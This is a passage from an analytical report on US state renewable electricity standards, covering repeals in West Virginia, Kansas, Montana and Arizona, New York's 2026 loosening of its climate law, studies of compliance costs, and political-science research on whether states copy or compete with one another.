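Opponents of Ohio's standard had help from outside the state. In 2012, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and companies that drafts model bills, adopted one that would repeal renewable standards. The Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, had proposed that bill. Seitz served on ALEC's board. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded with money from the Koch brothers, whose company has large oil and gas interests, campaigned against the standards in Kansas and elsewhere.

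The campaign argued that standards raise electricity prices and that government should not choose which technologies succeed. In 2013, legislators in many states introduced bills to repeal or weaken their standards, but no state repealed its standard. Like the campaign for 100 percent targets, this one could produce similar bills in neighbouring states even if those states were not responding to each other.

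**West Virginia** became the first state to repeal its standard, in early 2015, soon after Republicans took control of the legislature. A Democratic governor signed the repeal. The 2009 law had called for 25 percent by 2025, but suppliers could meet it with natural gas and several coal technologies, so it had done little for wind or solar power and few companies had a reason to defend it.

**Kansas** turned its renewable requirement of 20 percent by 2020 into a voluntary goal in May 2015. Its wind industry was large enough to bargain, and accepted the change after legislators agreed to drop a proposed tax on wind power. Utilities had largely met the target by then. Wind power kept growing without the mandate and now supplies about half of the electricity generated there.

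**Montana** repealed its standard in 2021, a few months after a Republican became governor for the first time in 16 years. The requirement had been 15 percent since 2015. NorthWestern Energy, the largest utility, had met the main target but struggled with a separate rule that required it to buy power from small local projects.

The timing in West Virginia and Montana mirrors that of the 100 percent laws, many of which passed in the first year after Democrats gained full control. But a Republican legislature approved Ohio's standard in 2008, and Republican governors signed many of the early laws. The party later changed its position. Stokes attributes much of that change to utilities, fossil fuel companies and their allies. National arguments over climate policy were also becoming more partisan then, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

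### Arizona voters reject a higher target

The Arizona Corporation Commission, the five elected officials who regulate the state's utilities, voted 4 to 1 in 2006 to require 15 percent renewable power by 2025, according to Axios' *Mayes hints at possible legal action if Corporation Commission repeals renewable energy* (2025). The commission wanted to protect customers from high fuel prices like those that followed Hurricane Katrina's damage to gas and oil facilities in 2005.

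In November 2018, Arizonans rejected Proposition 127, which would have written a standard of 50 percent renewable electricity by 2030 into the state constitution. It won about 31 percent of the vote. Nevadans approved the same target that day, and Tom Steyer's organisation paid for both campaigns.

The biggest difference was the utility's position. NV Energy had announced support for a 50 percent target, while the parent company of Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest utility, spent about $38 million to defeat Proposition 127. Its campaign told voters that their bills would rise sharply. Money alone may not explain such a wide margin, but the two results fit Stokes's claim that renewable advocates do much better when the main utility doesn't oppose them.

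Events in Arizona fit less well with the explanation that worked best in Colorado, where Xcel backed higher targets partly because it could earn a return on the new plants. APS owns plants too, but it also operates and partly owns Palo Verde, a nuclear plant that produces about a quarter of the state's electricity. Nuclear power did not count toward Proposition 127's target, and APS said that so much solar power would force the plant to close. The measure also offered APS none of the terms Xcel had obtained, such as a right to build some of the new plants without competing for them.

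In 2020 APS adopted its own goal of 100 percent clean electricity by 2050, which nuclear power could help meet. Its objection in 2018 was therefore at least partly to the list of eligible sources and the terms. The commission worked on a similar standard for years and eventually weakened the proposal to 100 percent clean power by 2070. Commissioners still rejected it 3 to 2, according to Arizona PBS's *Clean energy proposal voted down by Arizona Corporation Commission* (2022).

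### The vote to repeal

The Arizona Corporation Commission, by then all Republican, voted unanimously on March 4, 2026 to repeal the 15 percent rule. It gave its reasons in *ACC votes to eliminate Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff (REST) rules* (2026), saying that three utilities had met the target, collected more than $2.3 billion in surcharges from customers over 20 years, and spent over $779 million on incentives that went to some customers at the expense of others.

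The commission's best example of waste is the Solana solar plant. APS signed a 30-year contract for its power when solar was expensive. By 2026 APS had paid $1.125 billion, and its customers had overpaid by $274.3 million relative to the market price, about a quarter of the total. The contract has at least 17 years left.

Commission chair Nick Myers later said the mandates had made customers overpay by almost $4 billion. The surcharges and the Solana losses together come to about $2.6 billion, well below his figure, and the surcharges also paid for renewable power and rooftop systems that had some value.

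Opponents of the repeal said it would save customers very little. Axios reported that an economic analysis prepared for the commission estimated that household bills might fall by $1 to $2 a month. The analysis also warned of less transparency, less certainty for investors and possibly slower growth in renewable power. Spector reports in *Arizona cuts key renewables policy as clean energy market takes off* that utilities still have to honour contracts such as Solana's, and that a commission spokesperson confirmed customers will keep paying for them through surcharges.

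APS had also asked the commission for a 14 percent rate increase that would add $240 a year to the average household bill, according to *Asleep at the Switch* (2026), a Sierra Club report critical of the commission. That is $20 a month, at least ten times what the repeal might save. The Sierra Club put summer bills at around $300 a month, so the saving would be less than 1 percent of that.

Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes tried to stop the repeal. She had voted for the standard in 2006 as a Republican commissioner and is now a Democrat. According to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Challenges Corporation Commission's Repeal of Renewable Energy Standards*, the commission voted before completing the economic analysis its own procedures required, so the public could not comment on the finished version.

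Arizona's repeal of its renewable standard needs the attorney general's approval to take effect, and her office refused it in May 2026. The Arizona Corporation Commission responded in *ACC to explore options after disapproval of Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff* (2026) that the state constitution gives it sole authority over rates, and that the attorney general may review a rule's form and legal basis but not its merits. It told its lawyers to look for ways to enforce the repeal. Barbose counts the standard as repealed, but his policy data end in April 2026, before the refusal.

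### Who wanted the repeal

Stokes's theory explains the 2018 vote better than the 2026 one. The 15 percent rule was no longer a serious burden on utilities. APS got 16 percent of its retail sales from solar and wind power in 2024, and Tucson Electric Power got just under 23 percent, according to This Is Tucson. One utility told the commission that most of its renewable costs would continue after a repeal. There is little sign that utilities led the repeal effort.

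The pressure came more visibly from Republican politics. Kevin Thompson and another commissioner had campaigned on ending the rule. In 2026 Thompson and Myers faced primary challengers who promised to stop the "Green New Deal" and oppose rate increases. Thompson and one of the challengers, Ralph Heap, won nominations, and Myers lost (Guides.vote's *Nonpartisan Voters Guide to the 2026 Arizona Corporation Commission* (2026)). That July the commission also repealed the state's electric efficiency standard, although APS and Tucson Electric Power had already exceeded it (Arizona Corporation Commission's *Chairman Myers takes final vote to repeal outdated energy efficiency mandate* (2026)).

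Utilities may still have shaped those politics earlier. APS admitted in 2019 that it had spent about $10.7 million on the 2014 commission elections, when the commission was deciding how much to pay households for rooftop solar power. Stokes treats this as a clear case of a utility choosing its regulators. But the 2014 commissioners have left, and spending on their elections is at most a distant cause of a vote 12 years later.

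As in Texas, the mandate had few committed defenders because renewables had succeeded. Arizona ranked second among states for solar and battery construction in 2025, and developers were winning contracts on price, so renewable companies had less at stake than ten years earlier. Autumn Johnson, who leads the Arizona branch of the solar industry's trade association, argued against the repeal but called the standard "tiny" and "anemic". She was mostly concerned about the signal a repeal would send to investors.

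### The case against keeping a mandate

Commissioner Rene Lopez gave the simplest argument for repeal, which was that renewable energy is now cost-efficient and can stand on its own merit. Utilities will buy solar power without a mandate if it is the cheapest choice, and forcing them to buy it when it isn't makes customers pay extra. Arizona requires utilities that need new supply to consider bids from every kind of power source, and the commission believes this finds the cheapest reliable mix without a quota.

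Cost is a reasonable objection even to a standard that worked. Barbose finds that complying with renewable standards costs an average of about 5 percent of electricity bills across the states, ranging from less than 1 percent in seven states to more than 10 percent in four. A mandate can lock in a high price when a technology is new, as happened with Solana. Early buyers also helped make solar power cheaper for later ones, but Arizona's customers paid the premium while people elsewhere got much of the benefit.

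Thompson also objected on grounds of reliability. In a debate reported by Fischer (2026), in *Corp Comm candidates debate incentives for renewable energy*, he said batteries are not yet good enough to cover the night. Arizona had 4.7 gigawatts of batteries at the end of 2025, more than double the year before. If they can run for four hours at full power, a common design, they could supply an average of about 1.9 gigawatts over a ten-hour night. Demand on APS's system alone has peaked at 8.5 gigawatts. Thompson is right that batteries can't yet power the state through the night, but a 15 percent standard didn't require them to. His objection has more force against targets close to 100 percent.

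Defenders of the standard doubt that utilities will always choose the cheapest source without it. APS dropped its 100 percent clean goal in August 2025, extended the life of a large coal plant and began work on a 2-gigawatt gas plant, mainly to serve data centres. Federal tax credits for wind and solar are ending, and some Arizona counties and towns have made permits harder to get.

If the old standard were still in force, fast growth in demand could also require APS to buy more renewable power. If APS sold 10 percent more electricity than in 2024 and met all of the growth with gas, its solar and wind share would fall from 16 percent to 14.5 percent, below the standard. Based on the company's more recent figure of 19 percent renewable power, sales would have to grow by about 27 percent before APS fell below it. The extra purchases would cost customers little if solar remained the cheapest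 option, and more if gas was cheaper.

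## New York and the cost of high targets

In 2004 New York set a target of 25 percent renewable electricity, and by 2019 it had raised the target to 70 percent. Colorado and Texas met their early targets ahead of schedule, but New York fell so far behind that its officials conceded they would miss the 2030 deadline for reaching 70 percent. In May 2026 a Democratic governor and legislature weakened the climate law that had set the 70 percent target, but they left the target in place.

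### From 25 percent to 70

New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, set the state's first standard in 2004, requiring renewables to supply 25 percent of the state's electricity by 2013. Existing plants, mostly large hydropower, already supplied about 19 percent, so the state needed only about 6 more percentage points in nine years. The commission later raised the target to 30 percent by 2015, and in 2016 to 50 percent by 2030. The 2016 policy, called the Clean Energy Standard, also paid nuclear plants to stay open.

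In 2019 the legislature set targets itself in the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act, which required 70 percent renewable electricity by 2030 and a zero-emission grid by 2040, according to Troutman's *New York Adopts the Nation’s Most Aggressive Clean Energy Goals*. Raising the 2030 target by 20 points meant that the renewable share had to grow about 1.8 percentage points a year faster. The commission then expanded its own standard to match, according to an announcement reprinted by NS Energy.

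In most states, electricity suppliers obtain their own certificates. In New York, a state agency, the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA), asks developers for bids and signs long-term contracts to buy certificates from the winners. The state's progress depends on whether those developers get their plants built and running.

### Why New York fell behind

As of May 2025, renewables supplied about 35.9 percent of New York's electricity, nuclear plants 24.8 percent and fossil fuels 39.3 percent, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. To reach 70 percent by 2030, the renewable share would have had to rise by nearly 7 percentage points a year, compared with the 2.7 points a year that California's 2018 law required.

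That month the commission estimated that plants already running or under contract would produce 73,292 gigawatt-hours in 2030, 41,145 short of the state's target, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Public Service Commission Adopts Biennial Review as Final*. On those figures, renewables would supply about 45 percent of the state's electricity that year.

The commission blamed high interest rates, inflation, weak transmission lines, slow permits and grid connections, and doubts about federal support. It also expected demand to grow. Because the target is 70 percent of the electricity customers use, every extra 1,000 gigawatt-hours of demand requires another 700 gigawatt-hours of renewable power.

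Higher interest rates were particularly damaging because developers had agreed to sell at prices set years before construction. Suppose a developer borrows $500 million for a wind farm and repays it over 25 years. An increase in the interest rate from 5 to 7 percent raises the annual payments from about $35.5 million to $42.9 million, but the fixed contract price does not rise to cover the difference.

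Developers sought billions of dollars more from customers for four offshore wind farms and 86 projects on land, and in October 2023 the commission refused, according to the New York State Public Service Commission's *PSC Issues Decision to Preserve Competitive Renewable Energy Market and Protect Consumers* (2023). It reaffirmed the state's renewable targets in the same announcement. A 2024 audit by the state comptroller listed cancelled projects among the reasons New York was off track. The refusal protected customers from higher prices but probably made the target harder to meet.

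In 2025 the commission authorised three more rounds of bidding of about 5,600 gigawatt-hours each, for 2027, 2028 and 2029. New York would need more than seven rounds of that size to close the gap. Winners have five years to start operating, so a project chosen in 2027 could open as late as 2032.

Even so, the commission declined to officially postpone the 2030 target (French (2025), *New York defers on renewable targets*). Two members of the council that advises the state on the climate law asked the commission that summer to hold a hearing on a delay (French (2025), *NY Climate Action Council members call for delaying renewable targets*). In January 2026, the Coalition for Safe and Reliable Energy filed a petition under a section of the Public Service Law that lets the commission suspend or modify the 70 percent and 2040 targets after a hearing, according to comments by the Independent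 Power Producers of New York (2026).

The Empire Center's *It Is Time to Rethink New York’s Renewable Energy Mandates* supported a review, arguing that the state's electricity prices were high and had risen sharply since 2019. Environmental groups answered that natural gas was also getting more expensive, so it was a bad time to retreat from other sources (NYLCV's *Environmental Leaders Urge New York’s Public Service Commission to Reject Effort*).

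New York's utilities had little reason to defend the target. The state bars them from owning power plants, so they could not earn the returns that helped win over Xcel in Colorado and NV Energy in Nevada. King (2026) reports in *Banned from owning power plants, NY utilities now want to build solar* that by August 2026 they were asking for permission to build solar and wind farms, and the commission was considering it. If Colorado is a guide, approval would make the utilities powerful supporters of the standard.

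### What the 2026 law changed

The 2019 act limited emissions from the whole economy, not just electricity, and required the state's environmental agency to write rules by January 2024 to enforce the limits. Governor Kathy Hochul's administration prepared a "cap-and-invest" programme, which would have charged polluters for their emissions and spent the money on the energy transition, but she shelved it in January 2025. Environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a court ordered the agency to issue the rules by February 6, 2026, or get the legislature to change the law.

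The state appealed, which suspended the order, and Hochul asked the legislature to amend the climate law. It passed her amendments in the budget on May 26, 2026, two days before the appeal was due to be argued. *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026), from the Sabin Center, a climate law centre at Columbia University, gives this history and analyses the new text.

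| | 2019 act | After May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cut by 2030 | 40 percent, with rules to enforce it | No duty to write rules that enforce it |
| Emissions cut by 2040 | None | 60 percent, if feasible and cost effective |
| Emissions cut by 2050 | 85 percent, binding | 85 percent, binding |
| Rules due | January 1, 2024 | December 31, 2028 |
| Renewable electricity by 2030 | 70 percent | 70 percent |
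| Zero-emission electricity by 2040 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Barbose says this change eliminates the economy-wide targets that the electricity standards are based on, and that the effects on the standards are still to be determined. But the enacted bill, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C A. 10008--C* (2026), did not amend the section that contains the emissions limits, and it kept the agency's duty to enforce the 2050 limit. Barbose's policy data end in April, before the bill passed, which may explain the difference.

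The electricity targets are in a different statute, the Public Service Law. The budget bill amended that law too. The New York State Assembly's *A10008 Summary* lists changes to utility rates, executive pay and solar connections, but none to the 70 percent or 2040 targets. A commission decision on the coalition's petition could therefore affect the standards more directly than the amendments did.

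The amendments also changed how the state counts emissions. A metric ton of leaked methane used to count as 84 tons of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over 20 years. The state now uses the effect over 100 years, which lowers the figure to about 28. It has also stopped counting emissions released elsewhere when companies extract and transport the fossil fuels New York imports. Without any change in fuel use, an international method close to the new one lowers the state's 2023 emissions from 354 million tons to 191 million and raises its measured reduction since 1990 from 14.8 percent to 24 percent.

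This makes natural gas look cleaner, which could help new gas plants and pipelines get approval. Delaying the rules also delays any cap-and-invest money that might have paid for renewable power. Both could make the 70 percent requirement harder to meet, even though neither changes the requirement itself.

### Why a Democratic state loosened its law

Hochul argued that the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy had made the 2019 targets unrealistic, and that meeting them would make energy prices soar. Environmental advocates disputed her cost estimates. Ajasa and Garber (2026) report in *State Budget Thrashes Landmark Climate Law* that legislators at first seemed firmly opposed to changing the law. But the budget was nearly two months late, and Assemblymember Anna Kelles said there would have been no deal without the changes.

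The vote is therefore weak evidence that most Democratic legislators had turned against the old targets, and better evidence of what a governor can win through a budget. Still, Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers, as they had when they passed the act. Party control helps explain which states adopted 100 percent targets, but Democratic control was not enough to protect New York's climate law once energy bills became the main issue.

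New York's reputation did not protect its climate targets either. In Bloomberg Government's *New York Green Advocates Reckon With Climate Loss to Hochul*, an advocate said that ten states had binding climate targets and that the changes moved New York "to the back" of the group. Kelles called the retreat embarrassing. If states raise targets partly to outrank one another, a state near the top should be reluctant to give up its place. Some New Yorkers were reluctant, but they lost to a governor worried about household costs.

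The new law treats competition with other states as a reason for caution. It directs the environmental agency to consider the state's economic growth and "competitiveness" when it writes the rules. The state's main business lobby welcomed the amendments as reasonable and necessary.

Hochul still supports clean energy projects. In July she defended her record by pointing to solar construction, a major new transmission line and plans for more nuclear power, all in support of the 2050 goal (Colman 2026, *NY governor*). E&E News' *New York codifies energy plan calling for continued fossil fuel investments* reported that her appointees had already approved a state energy plan that put affordability and reliability ahead of ambitious climate targets.

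During the 2026 campaign for governor, Kathy Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, blamed her for rising utility bills. She talked about rebates and federal policy and barely mentioned the delay to the state's climate law, according to *Climate-law delay enters Hochul-Blakeman energy debate* (2026). She may have thought that talking about the delay would lose her support among environmentalists without winning her much credit for lower bills.

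### Other leading states ease off

Three other states that had been raising their targets also loosened them in 2025 or 2026, while Maine raised its target further. Barbose is the source for the changes in the table.

| State | What changed | What stayed | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Lower requirement for its main class of renewables; landfill gas and some biomass no longer count | A binding standard | Democratic |
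| New Jersey | Main renewable target for 2026 frozen at the 2025 level | Later increases | Democratic |
| North Carolina | No 2030 clean electricity target for Duke Energy | The 2050 target | Republican legislature, Democratic governor |
| Maine | Targets for one class of renewables extended to 2040; new class that includes nuclear power | Its other renewable requirements | Democratic |

Connecticut's cut is smaller than the percentages suggest because the list of eligible sources also shrank. Suppose a standard falls from 40 to 30 percent, and suppliers had been meeting 5 of those 40 points with landfill gas and biomass. If those sources no longer count, the amount suppliers need from other sources falls by only 5 points, from 35 to 30.

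Even a change that Barbose classes as minor, such as New Jersey's freeze, can move certificate prices a good deal. Suppose a supplier's obligation stays at 35 percent of sales instead of rising to 38, and certificates cost $30 each. The freeze saves the supplier 90 cents per megawatt-hour sold. If the certificate price then falls by $10, as it did in the Mid-Atlantic in 2025 partly because of the freeze, the supplier saves another $3.50 on the 35 percent it still has to cover. The lower price also saved suppliers in neighbouring states money and reduced the income of renewable plants that sell certificates there.

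The main counterexample is Maine. Its certificate prices had been low because it accepted many biomass plants, but prices rose as a newer, stricter class of requirements took effect. Lawmakers extended that class to 2040 anyway. They also created a class that includes nuclear power, which gave suppliers a wider choice of sources for part of the obligation, much as other states did when they added a clean standard to a renewable one.

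### What compliance costs customers

Barbose's average compliance cost of about 5 percent comes to $7.50 on a monthly electricity bill of $150. The cost would be less than $1.50 in the seven states where compliance is cheapest and more than $15 in the four where it is most expensive. Barbose is estimating how much more suppliers spend than they would have without the standard. Where customers can choose their supplier, he adds up the cost of certificates and compliance payments. Where utilities own plants or buy power under long contracts, he mostly relies on estimates by utilities and regulators of how much more the renewable power cost than the alternative.

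Special requirements for solar power account for the highest costs. New Jersey and Massachusetts are phasing out older solar programmes with expensive certificates, so those costs should fall. Costs are generally lower in states whose utilities buy power and certificates together under long contracts than in states where certificates are bought separately.

The percentages can mislead when electricity gets more expensive for other reasons. If the bill rises from $150 to $180 and the standard still costs $7.50, the standard's share falls from 5 percent to 4.2 percent. Barbose also warns that his figures leave out some costs and benefits. For example, they do not fully count the expense of backing up wind and solar power, or the savings when wind farms push down wholesale prices, as they did in Texas.

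### A much higher estimate

Greenstone and Nath (2019), in *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver?*, tried to measure all of these costs at once. They compared electricity prices from 1990 to 2015 in states that adopted a standard with prices in states that did not, rather than adding up what suppliers spend. Because states adopted their standards in different years, the comparison can separate the effect of a standard from nationwide price changes in a given year.

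They also tried to measure how much new renewable power each standard required. Minnesota's standard required 14.2 percent six years after the state adopted it, but renewables already supplied 5.3 percent when it passed, so the net requirement was 8.9 percent. Across the states with a standard, the total requirement after seven years averaged 5.1 percent of generation, and the net requirement averaged 1.8 percent.

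| Years after adoption | Net renewable requirement | Increase in average retail price |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.8 percent of generation | 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 11 percent |
| 12 | 4.2 percent of generation | 2.0 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 17 percent |

In their April 2019 version, Greenstone and Nath put the cost of avoiding a metric ton of carbon dioxide at between $130 and $460, several times the usual estimates of the damage a ton does. For example, in a state that uses 100 million megawatt-hours a year, a price increase of 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour costs customers $1.3 billion. That is $130 per ton if the standard cuts emissions by 10 million tons, and $260 if it cuts them by 5 million. The estimate of emissions therefore matters as much as the estimate of prices, and Greenstone and Nath acknowledge that their emissions estimate is imprecise.

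They attribute the high prices to costs that a comparison of individual plants leaves out. Wind and solar power need backup when there is too little wind or sun, and they often need long transmission lines. They can also push older plants into early retirement while customers are still paying for them.

These costs are hard to reconcile with an 11 percent increase. Greenstone and Nath cite figures showing that wind and solar power cost about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour more than gas, and that new transmission adds about 1.5 cents for wind. If a standard replaces 1.8 percent of generation at an extra 3.5 cents, the average price rises by about 0.06 cents. Even the full 5.1 percent requirement would raise it by only 0.18 cents. Either backup and early plant retirements account for nearly all of the remaining increase, or something else raised prices in the same states.

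Other policies could also explain the price changes, since states that adopted renewable standards were often also funding energy efficiency, opening their electricity markets to competition or joining carbon trading programmes. Greenstone and Nath control for several electricity policies and find no meaningful difference in price trends before adoption. This answers part of the objection, but they cannot rule out the effect of an unmeasured change that happened at about the same time as the standard.

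A later study, *The U.S. Manufacturing Sector's Response to Higher Electricity Prices* (Wolverton, Shadbegian and Gray, 2022), found a much smaller effect for factories. It used records from individual plants between 1992 and 2015 to match plants in states with a standard to similar ones elsewhere, and found that plants in states with a standard paid about 2 percent more for electricity. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Greenstone and Nath found the largest increases among households. But the gap is wide enough that 11 percent looks more like a high estimate than a settled figure.

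Both studies also stop in 2015, when most standards were still modest and solar power was much more expensive. They offer little evidence of what it costs to go from 50 to 70 percent renewable electricity today. Greenstone and Nath add that early standards may have made later emissions cuts cheaper by improving the technology, a benefit their cost per ton does not include.

### How much renewable power the standards added

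Renewable and clean electricity standards required about 40 percent of the growth in non-hydro renewable generation between 2000 and 2025. The share they caused could be lower or higher. Developers would have built some of those plants without a mandate, but some early mandates may have helped create an industry that went on to build in states without one.

The share varies widely by region. In the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic, requirements grew faster than renewable generation there, and suppliers covered part of the gap with imported power or certificates. Barbose takes this as a sign that standards were a key driver in those regions. In Texas and the Midwest, renewable generation grew far more than the standards required. Nationally, standards have become less important. Plants that serve or could serve them made up 60 to 70 percent of new renewable capacity in earlier years but only 34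 percent in 2025, as companies voluntarily bought more renewable power.

*Causal Effects of Renewable Portfolio Standards on Renewable Investments and Generation* (Deschenes, Malloy and McDonald, 2023) estimates the effect of the standards by comparing states over time, using data from 1990 to 2019. The researchers used newer statistical methods designed for policies that states adopt in different years and whose effects build up slowly. They found that a standard added 600 to 1,200 megawatts of wind capacity on average, an increase of about 44 percent, and that most of it came at least five years after the standard took effect. They found no significant effect on solar capacity.

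The delay matters for the theory that a new industry pushes for the next increase. If most of the wind farms are built after the first five years, their owners can't do much to help pass a law in year three. Ohio froze its mandate after only six years.

### What higher bills do to public support

Hochul's worry about bills has some support in survey research. In *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support in the United States*, Stokes and Warshaw (2017) described a proposed renewable standard to survey respondents and randomly varied the details. Some heard that it would raise household electricity bills. Others heard about its effects on jobs or pollution, or about which party's politicians supported it. Because the details were assigned at random, differences in support between the groups should come from the information they received.

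Most people in most states supported a renewable electricity standard in general, but support fell when they expected to pay more for electricity. Jobs, cleaner air and backing from both parties increased support. In many states, these details could determine whether a majority supported the standard.

A survey respondent hears the price just before answering, but a customer whose bill goes up may not know how much of the increase comes from a renewable standard. Politicians and companies can offer their own explanation, as Arizona's largest utility did in 2018. Blakeman could blame Hochul for high bills even after she had loosened the law.

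## What statistical studies say about competition between states

A history of one state can show that a governor's veto or a utility's change of position mattered there, but not how often the same thing happened elsewhere. Political scientists have therefore compared all the states. Most of their studies test whether a state becomes more likely to pass a renewable standard once its neighbours have one.

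### A race for jobs

Rabe suggested an economic motive for a race between states. States consistently expected renewable power to bring development and local jobs, and many treated lower greenhouse gas emissions as a secondary benefit. By mid-2006, eight of the 22 states on his list had revised their standards.

A state may want the jobs from a wind farm whatever its neighbours do, so an economic motive doesn't prove competition. Davies found the legislative records full of open attempts to attract renewable industry but concluded that states were not racing toward stricter standards. A substantial minority of states had no standard. The laws that passed varied widely instead of converging, and a minority of states weakened theirs when they amended them.

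Davies's evidence counts against a race among nearly all the states, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The north-eastern states could have tried to outdo one another while the Southeast, which had no standards in 2006, took no part.

### Two ways to measure influence

Researchers use an event-history model to study when states adopt renewable electricity standards. They list every state in every year and mark the year each one passed its first standard. They then estimate how the chance of passing one depends on income, ideology, wind resources and the share of neighbouring states that already have a standard. In the usual version, a state leaves the data after it passes its first standard.

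Neighbouring states tend to resemble each other, which can make them seem to influence each other even when they don't. Suppose ten liberal states on the coast each have a 20 percent chance of adopting a standard in any year, ten conservative states inland each have a 2 percent chance, and no state's decision affects any other's. After a few years, most states with adopting neighbours will be on the coast, so states with adopting neighbours will seem about ten times as likely to adopt as states without them. The difference disappears if a researcher compares coastal states only with each other.

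A paired-state model tracks whether one state moves toward another. Fifty states make 2,450 pairs (50 × 49), counting Ohio's response to Michigan separately from Michigan's response to Ohio. For each pair and year, the researcher records whether the first state adopted a policy that the second already had. The twentieth state to adopt counts as moving toward all 19 earlier adopters, even if its legislators have never heard of their laws. The researcher therefore tests whether states move toward their neighbours, or toward states with similar politics, more often than toward the rest.

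Neither model records why legislators acted. Researchers have to infer the reason from the pattern, and several processes can leave similar patterns.

| Process | Pattern to expect | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for investment | States respond to rivals for the same plants and write rules that favour local projects | Local unions and developers who want the work, with no rival state involved |
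| Competition for leadership | States respond to the highest target in the country, wherever it is, and try to exceed it | A national campaign for the same higher target |
| Imitation or learning | States copy the terms used by neighbours or political allies and seldom go further | Similar states that reach the same answer separately |
| Common causes | States act when party control or prices change, whatever their neighbours have done | A race that affects every state at once |

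### Do neighbours matter?

Early studies disagreed about whether states adopted renewable standards because their neighbours had. Chandler found in 2009 that states were more likely to adopt a standard if their neighbours had one, and that states outside the region made no difference. Like Rabe, she credited competition, according to the literature review in Smithwood (2011), *Competition and Collaboration in Renewable Portfolio Standard Adoption and Policy Design*. Matisoff (2008), in *The Adoption of State Climate Change Policies and Renewable Portfolio Standards*, had tested both neighbours' influence and states' own characteristics, and concluded that the states' own characteristics mattered more. In 2010 Lyon and Yin also found no convincing evidence of influence across borders once they accounted for conditions within each state. They found adoption more likely where Democrats held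 more legislative seats, the renewable industry was organised, and wind and solar resources were good.

Matisoff and Edwards (2013), in *Kindred Spirits or Intergovernmental Competition?*, tested competition more directly. They studied eight energy policies in the 48 contiguous states from 1990 onward. Three of them, renewable standards and two kinds of corporate tax credit, seemed likely to attract business. The other five, such as personal tax credits and efficiency rules for public buildings, gave states less reason to compete. If competition spread policies, those three should have passed between neighbouring states more readily than the other five.

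They also tried a different set of peers, using groups that the political scientist Jack Walker made in 1969 based on the order in which states adopted 88 policies between 1870 and 1966. Some states in his groups share a border and others do not. The table gives the estimated effect of each set of peers on the adoption of a renewable standard.

| Share of adopters among | Coefficient without other factors | Coefficient with other factors |
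|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring states | 3.49 | −0.48 |
| States in the same Walker group | 4.99 | 9.24 |

These coefficients are changes in the log odds of adoption, and their size implies that the share of neighbours with standards is measured from 0 to 1. On that scale, a coefficient of 3.49 means that a state where half the neighbours had standards had about 5.7 times the odds of adopting them in a given year as a state where none did. After Matisoff and Edwards controlled for income, ideology, energy resources and other conditions, the estimate became slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

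That is evidence against a large neighbour effect, but it is not very precise. The margin of error around −0.48 runs from about −3.2 to 2.2, so if half of a state's neighbours have standards, the true effect could be anything from an 80 percent cut in the odds to a tripling.

The estimate for the Walker groups, by contrast, looks too large. A coefficient of 9.24 means that adoption by half the group multiplied a state's odds of adopting by about 100. Matisoff and Edwards interpret this as states learning from a fixed set of peers, but some of the effect is probably shared political culture that the other variables miss. All eight states in one group adopted a renewable standard, compared with four of 17 in another. States that have made similar choices for a century might do so again without learning from one another.

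None of the three business policies spread to neighbouring states once the model included other factors. States were less likely to offer corporate tax credits for renewable power if their neighbours did. Matisoff and Edwards note that the theory is vague here, since a competing state could either copy its rival or try something different. The lack of copying is therefore weaker evidence against competition than it first appears.

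*Information Exchange and Policy Adoption Decisions* (Carley, Evans and Konisky, 2018), a paired-state study using data from 1997 to 2013, found that neighbours did matter. The predicted probability that one state would follow another's renewable standard was 0.11 higher if the two shared a border and 0.12 higher if they had similar ideologies. The model accounted for fewer conditions within each state and left out income, so the neighbour effect may partly reflect similarities between states that Matisoff and Edwards controlled for.

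The 2018 study also asked energy officials which states their own state looked to, and why. It received usable answers from 112 officials in 46 states, only about 6 percent of those contacted. Location and ideology made up just over 40 percent of the reasons they gave. Other reasons included shared energy markets, similar interest groups and long-standing relationships. Colorado officials, for instance, named Minnesota and Oklahoma as states they had traditional ties with.

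These links helped predict which states followed each other. The probability that a state adopted another state's renewable standard rose by 5 percentage points if its officials said they looked to that state because of shared energy markets or resources, and by 6 percentage points if they cited a traditional relationship. Each reason explained only 8 to 12 percent of the effect of sharing a border, so most of that effect remains unexplained.

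Most of the same links also predicted which states opened their electricity markets to competition, a policy with different goals and supporters. Officials seem to look to the same places for ideas whatever the policy, which fits learning or imitation better than a contest over renewable targets. But the survey did not list rivalry as a reason, so officials who saw another state as a competitor had no obvious way to say so.

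### Raising a target is a different decision

Most of this evidence concerns a state's first standard. A state that passed a 10 percent standard in 1999 and raised it to 20 percent in 2005 would have left the Matisoff and Edwards data in 1999, so the data would not include the increase. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a ratchet, which consists of these later increases.

Carley and colleagues studied how states adopted, designed and amended renewable electricity standards from 1996 to 2009, treating each as a separate decision. They found that states followed their peers when they adopted a standard or chose its design. When states amended their standards, conditions within the state had a stronger influence than other states did.

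This finding is the most direct statistical evidence against competitive ratcheting. If states raised their targets mainly to match or beat one another, outside influence should have been strongest in amendments. But the finding is only about the relative strength of outside influence, so other states may still have had some effect.

Hoffer counted more than 207 legislative changes up to 2014. She found that income, ideology and education helped explain states' decisions to adopt and amend mandates, though their effects differed by the kind of decision. Other state and federal policies also mattered. Her case studies suggested that states influenced one another, but she advised caution in interpreting her statistical results.

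### How ambitious the target is

Berry, Laird and Stefes analyzed states' decisions to act separately from the ambition of the resulting laws. They counted 29 new standards and 33 amendments between 1994 and 2009. They measured ambition as the yearly rise in renewable share that a law required, which is similar to the stringency formula but doesn't adjust for coverage. The average was slightly more than 1 percentage point a year, and the highest was 2.73.

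The statistical model has two stages. The first estimates whether a state passes or amends a standard in a given year, and the second estimates how ambitious the law is. The first stage is needed because states that act differ from those that don't, so looking only at the laws that passed could distort the results.

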